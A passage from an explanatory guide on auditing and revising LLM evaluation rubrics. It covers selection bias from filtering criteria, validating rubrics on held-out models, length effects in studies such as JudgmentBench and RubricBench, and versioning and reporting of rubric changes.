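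When Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the same damaged rubrics along with the 60 originals and asked it to name the fault, it was right 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, which had measurements of the undamaged version of every rubric, while Claude saw one version at a time and had to consider that it might have no fault. The classifier's 75.0% accuracy shows that different faults affect the measurements differently, but it doesn't show how well the method would diagnose a new rubric in practice, when a team has no undamaged original to compare against.

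Claude's errors matter to anyone who asks a language model to review a rubric. It recognised only 18% of the originals as sound, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification. Some of the originals may have had real faults, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

### Weights that favour less essential criteria

Aich and colleagues also checked whether the experts had given more points to more essential criteria. For each of the 60 original rubrics, they calculated the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their content validity ratios. In 12 rubrics every criterion had the same ratio, so the correlation was undefined. The correlation was negative in 10 of the other 48, meaning that less essential criteria tended to have more weight in those rubrics.

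The average correlation between weights and expert votes was only 0.195, so the two agreed weakly. The number of negative correlations is harder to interpret, because a correlation over a few criteria is very uncertain. With 15 criteria, its standard error is about 0.27. If the true correlation were 0.195 in every rubric, about 11 of the 48 would be negative by chance. The result is a good reason to compare weights with expert votes, but weak evidence that any one of the ten rubrics with negative correlations is badly weighted.

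The "experts" who voted were also simulated by GPT-5.5, which read each task's instructions and invented five specialists, such as an interventional cardiologist and a paramedic for a task on emergency heart care. A single model's mistakes can affect all five votes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Human experts wrote the rubrics, and where their weights conflict with the simulated votes, the humans may be right. A team with access to real specialists should ask them about at least the criteria it plans to delete.

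In a long rubric, a response can fail an essential criterion and still score well, even when the weights are sensible. Aich and colleagues calculated how much of the total score a response could keep if it failed only the lowest-weighted criterion that most of the panel had called essential. The average was 95%, mostly because the rubrics were long. Failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 5%. Raising the weight of every essential criterion wouldn't help much when there are many of them, but a separate list of required criteria makes each failure visible.

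### Deciding what to do with each criterion

A team can combine the experts' votes with the item statistics once it has ruled out a faulty judge or unclear wording. A positive content validity ratio is a reasonable starting point for calling a criterion essential, although someone responsible for safety should be able to add one that the panel voted down. The variance between models or the item-rest correlation shows whether a criterion separates the models. Inverted criteria, which weaker models pass more often, don't fit into the table until someone has read them and found out why.

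| | Separates the models | Does not separate the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | Make it a required criterion and count it in the comparison score too. Example: the warning about bleeding, when three of twelve models often omit it. | Take it out of the comparison score, report it separately and run it on every new model. Example: the same warning, when all twelve models include it. |
| **Not essential** | Keep it with a small weight if experts consider it useful, and delete it if it rewards something irrelevant. Example: keep "Gives at least one sign of internal bleeding" but delete "Runs to more than 300 words". | Delete it. Example: "Opens with a greeting", when all twelve models do. |

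## Testing the revised rubric on new models and against human judgement

A revised rubric almost always looks better on the models that a team used to revise it. Some criteria separated those models only by luck, and a filter that keeps criteria with high correlations keeps the lucky ones along with the good ones. To find out how much of the improvement is real, the team needs to test the rubric on models it didn't use in the revision. Even a rubric that separates new models may do so by the length or style of their responses, so the team also needs to compare the rubric's scores with human judgement.

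### How a filter turns luck into discrimination

Suppose ten equally good models each give one response, and a coin toss decides every verdict on 200 criteria. Every criterion's true item-rest correlation is zero, but with ten models the observed correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so about 20% of them exceed 0.30. A team with a cut-off of 0.30 would keep about 40 of these worthless criteria.

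| | All 200 criteria | The 40 chosen criteria, same responses | The 40 chosen criteria, ten new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the rest of the original rubric | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Expected spread between equal models | 11 points | about 75 points | 24 points |

The filter has created a gap of about 75 points between models that don't differ. On new models, the spread falls to 24 points, which is what chance alone produces with 40 criteria. This is still more than the original 11 points because a shorter rubric gives noisier totals. Recalculating the correlations within the new rubric on the old responses wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would still average about 0.45.

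Real rubrics mix good and bad criteria. If 100 of the 200 criteria had a true correlation of 0.50 and the others had none, the same cut-off would keep about 74 of the good criteria and 20 of the worthless ones. With a larger panel of 66 independent models, fewer than 1% of worthless criteria would pass.

### Choosing on some models and measuring on the rest

The remedy is to choose the criteria with one group of models and test them on another:

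1. Set aside about a third of the models, keeping each model family together.
2. Carry out the whole revision with the remaining models, including any rewriting, weights and cut-offs. If a language model writes new criteria, it should not see responses from the models set aside.
3. Grade the models set aside with the revised rubric. Calculate the variance between models and the share of pairs that differ significantly.
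4. Do the same with the original rubric and with several random selections of criteria of the same size as the revised one.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with many different splits, and record the average result, the worst result and how often each criterion survives.
6. Build the final rubric using all the models. The results from the splits estimate how well it will work on new ones.

Repeating the split matters because each test group is small. If four of 12 models are set aside for testing, one split tests only six pairs of models, but there are 495 possible splits. These splits overlap heavily, so the variation between their results is not a standard error. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a similar design, selecting questions with a training sample of models and checking the selection on the remaining models.

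A team can hold out systems, criteria or prompts, and each choice tests something different. Luan and colleagues held out products, which tests whether the selected criteria work on new systems. Chen and colleagues split the criteria in half, which tests whether the chosen criteria agree with the others about the same systems. A team whose criteria apply to every prompt can also hold out prompts, to check that the criteria don't depend on a few unusual questions.

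### How well selections carry over

Published tests suggest that selected items often keep their discrimination on other models but don't always rank the models correctly. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used one group of models to choose sets of 100 questions, then tested the sets on Qwen3 models. When the selection also used Qwen3 models, the rank agreement with the full benchmark was perfect on five benchmarks and 0.966 on GSM8K. On MATH, a set of competition problems, agreement fell to 0.753 when the selection used Qwen2.5 and to 0.720 when it used a mixture of models. If no models tied, 88% and 86% of model pairs were in the same order as on the full benchmark. The questions still discriminated well, so checking only discrimination would have missed the change in order.

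Models from a new family are a harder test than new models from a familiar one. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose a few benchmarks and used a model's scores on them to predict its scores on the others, leaving out one family at a time. On MTEB, which tests models that turn text into lists of numbers, the predictions accounted for 87% of the variance in one family's scores but only 32% in another's. Leaving out a family barely changed which benchmarks the method chose, so most of the error came from the left-out models behaving differently from the rest.

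Some elaborate methods fail the comparison with random selections in step 4. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used item information to choose questions that would reproduce a full benchmark's ranking, but neither version of the method reliably beat random selection at any size. The data covered only 12 models. CalibratedRubric did beat random selection, so the benefit apparently depends on the data, and a team should measure it for its own rubric.

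### Separating models for the wrong reason

A criterion that rewards length can pass every test described so far, because some models consistently write more than others. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of rubrics for judging search results, reports six checks that need no human labels. It warns that a rubric can pass all six and still miss aspects of relevance.

The remaining check is whether the rubric gives higher scores to the responses that knowledgeable people prefer. An easy version uses pairs in which one response is clearly better. *RubricRAG* compared physicians' answers to HealthBench questions with answers that a language model wrote to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. Judges chose the physicians' answers more often with criteria written for the question than with five general ones such as "accuracy". The general criteria produced many ties because good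 and bad answers often both satisfied them. A rubric that fails this test is clearly unsuitable, but passing it doesn't show that the rubric can separate two good models.

### JudgmentBench

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran a harder test with 51 practising lawyers. The 30 tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from a private collection of realistic law-firm work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three intended levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), following instructions about features such as depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored one response from each level with the rubric or chose the better response in each pair of the same three. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

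| | Rubric scores | Choices between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by lawyers that favour the higher intended level (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| Comparisons by GPT-5.4 that favour the higher intended level | 42.7% | 59.9% |

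The rank correlations differ so much because pooling the lawyers' judgements magnifies a modest individual advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Adding more lawyers would not help the rubric in the same way if its criteria do not measure the qualities that distinguish the levels.

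The lawyers' total scores covered the full range, with no general ceiling effect. Yang and colleagues saw how poorly the criteria separated the intended levels only when they compared scores on individual criteria. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent responses scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%, so when scores differed, they only slightly favoured the better responses.

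With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the lower level outscored the higher one more often than the reverse. Better responses earned more positive points, but they also lost more points for faults, which cancelled the gain, possibly because longer responses give the judge more opportunities to find a fault. Removing the deductions greatly improved the ordering.

Length is also the main reason to doubt the lawyers' choices. The response at the higher intended level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the lower-quality response to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The share of pairs in which lawyers preferred the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

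A simple model splits the original advantage into a part *L* that goes with length and a part *Q* that doesn't. It assumes that being longer helps a response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437.

The solution is *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the advantage is associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would prefer the excellent response about 57% of the time, a little above the rubric's 54.2%. However, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions. The rewriting may also have changed more than length.

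The intended quality levels may also favour overall impressions over scoring by criteria. *SoK* objects that the instructions raised or lowered all the qualities together, whereas real legal answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric can capture that difference. It adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues tried responses with mixed strengths and found a similar advantage for choosing between pairs, but only with language models as judges. The study is good evidence that expert authorship and a wide range of totals don't guarantee a useful rubric, but weaker evidence that experts should stop using rubrics, especially because a preference doesn't include reasons or show whether a response meets a fixed standard.

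### RubricBench

The source of the criteria also matters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already recorded a preference. They selected pairs with complex instructions, flawed reasoning or a misleading appearance, such as a worse response that was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one or had better formatting.

Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their work into one rubric. Language models then chose the better response under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric.

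| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Writing more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four of its own rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Adding human criteria, however, raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two to 85.3% with eight.

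Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human one. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been reasonable, because the matching was strict and was done by a language model.

In one pair, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will grow to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates an answer. The model's rubric separates the two perfectly but wrongly gives the second a higher score.

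The low scores without a human rubric partly reflect the choice of pairs, since many were chosen because the worse response looked better. Current models are also stronger than these judges, so the gap may have narrowed. But all three conditions used the same pairs and judges, so the results are good evidence that the criteria caused much of the difference.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong about 15% of the time. In one case, both responses met every criterion, so the judge invented another criterion to break the tie. A team that wants to know how often its rubric fails to separate responses should therefore let the judge report ties.

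Results from one subject may not apply to another. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five language models used human rubrics to score several kinds of text. Their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8–0.9 on two sets of conversations and instructions, about 0.5 on news summaries, and below 0.3 on summaries of biomedical papers. A medical team would therefore be unwise to rely on a test that used ordinary conversations.

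### A small test with experts

A team can test its own rubric with a few hundred pairs of responses:

1. Choose pairs that the team did not use while revising the rubric, and include some in which the two responses are about the same length.
2. Ask at least two experts to choose the better response in each pair, in random order and without seeing the rubric or the models' names.
3. Grade the responses with the old and new rubrics. Count how often the response with the higher score is the one the experts preferred, with ties counting as half.
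4. Repeat the count with the number of words as the score. If the rubric does no better than word count, it may be measuring little else.

With 200 pairs and 65% agreement, the standard error of the agreement rate is 3.4 percentage points. A paired test can detect a smaller difference between the old and new rubrics than one would expect from this standard error.

How often the experts agree with one another indicates how often to expect the rubric to agree with them. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the responses. If experts agree on only two-thirds of a team's pairs, 65% agreement may be a good result for the rubric. When experts agree with one another but not with the rubric, someone should read the responses, because the experts may also have favoured the longer one.

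### What to report

A report on the revised rubric should show what changed and how strong the evidence for the revision is. The table gives an invented example with 60 original criteria and 12 models.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Criteria removed by each rule, in the order applied | 14 that every model passed, 3 that every model failed, 2 inverted and 5 unstable, leaving 36 |
| Required criteria now reported separately | 6 of the 14 that every model passed |
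| Ranks before and after | Fourth and fifth place swapped when the inverted criteria went |
| Pairs of models that differ significantly | 38 of 66 before, 39 after |
| The same share on models set aside, averaged over splits | 55% before, 56% after |
| Verdicts on which all judges agree | 91% before, 88% after |
| Agreement with experts on 200 new pairs | 64% before, 67% after |
| Share of points for drug safety | 45% before, 28% after |

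This revision shortened the rubric but did not make it much better at separating models. As with Prosa's filters, the fall in judge agreement isn't necessarily a problem. The fall in drug safety's share of the points is more serious, because the total now measures something different. The team should either restore that weight or state that the new total is only for comparing models. Aich and colleagues suggest a related figure, the share of all points assigned to criteria that a panel considers essential.

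The average number of criteria per question can hide questions that have lost most of theirs. Luan and colleagues report that their filters left between 6 and 47 criteria per question, with an average of 25. They also present their ranking as tiers, because the products in second and third place differ by only 0.19 percentage points.

### Version numbers, removed criteria and reruns

The rubric needs a new version number after any change that could alter a verdict or a total, including changes to wording, weights, prompts or the judge. Suppose a model passes 45 of 60 criteria in version 1, for a score of 75%. Version 2 drops 20 criteria that every model passed, so the same responses score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. A newer model then passes 28 of the 40 and scores 70%. Someone who compares that 70% with the first model's published 75% will conclude that the newer model is worse, but if it also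 met the 20 removed criteria, it would have scored 80% on version 1.

The same problem affects published benchmarks. The corrections to GSM8K changed DeepSeek-R1's rank so much that a GSM8K score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the benchmark version.

To link scores from two versions of the rubric, the team can grade stored responses from several older models with both. This requires more judge calls but no new responses. The team should store the prompts, responses and verdicts, along with the exact version of each model and the date of the test. A commercial product can change while keeping its name, and Luan and colleagues list changes in product versions among the limits of their benchmark.

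Removed criteria should stay on file with their wording, the reason for removal and a count such as "failed by 12 of 12 models". Sound criteria that every model failed are especially worth keeping, because deleting them leaves less room for better models to score higher. If a new model passes one of these criteria, that criterion now separates models and can return to the rubric.

A new model should first answer all the current prompts, including those for required criteria. The team should also score its responses on the sound criteria in the archive that earlier models failed. The full analysis should be rerun when the leading models no longer differ significantly, when a new model falls outside the range of the old panel, or when the judge changes. Leading models can go from the floor of a benchmark to its ceiling within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, so an annual review may come too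 late. For each rerun, the team also needs new pairs for the experts, because a test set that has guided one revision is no longer an independent check on the next.
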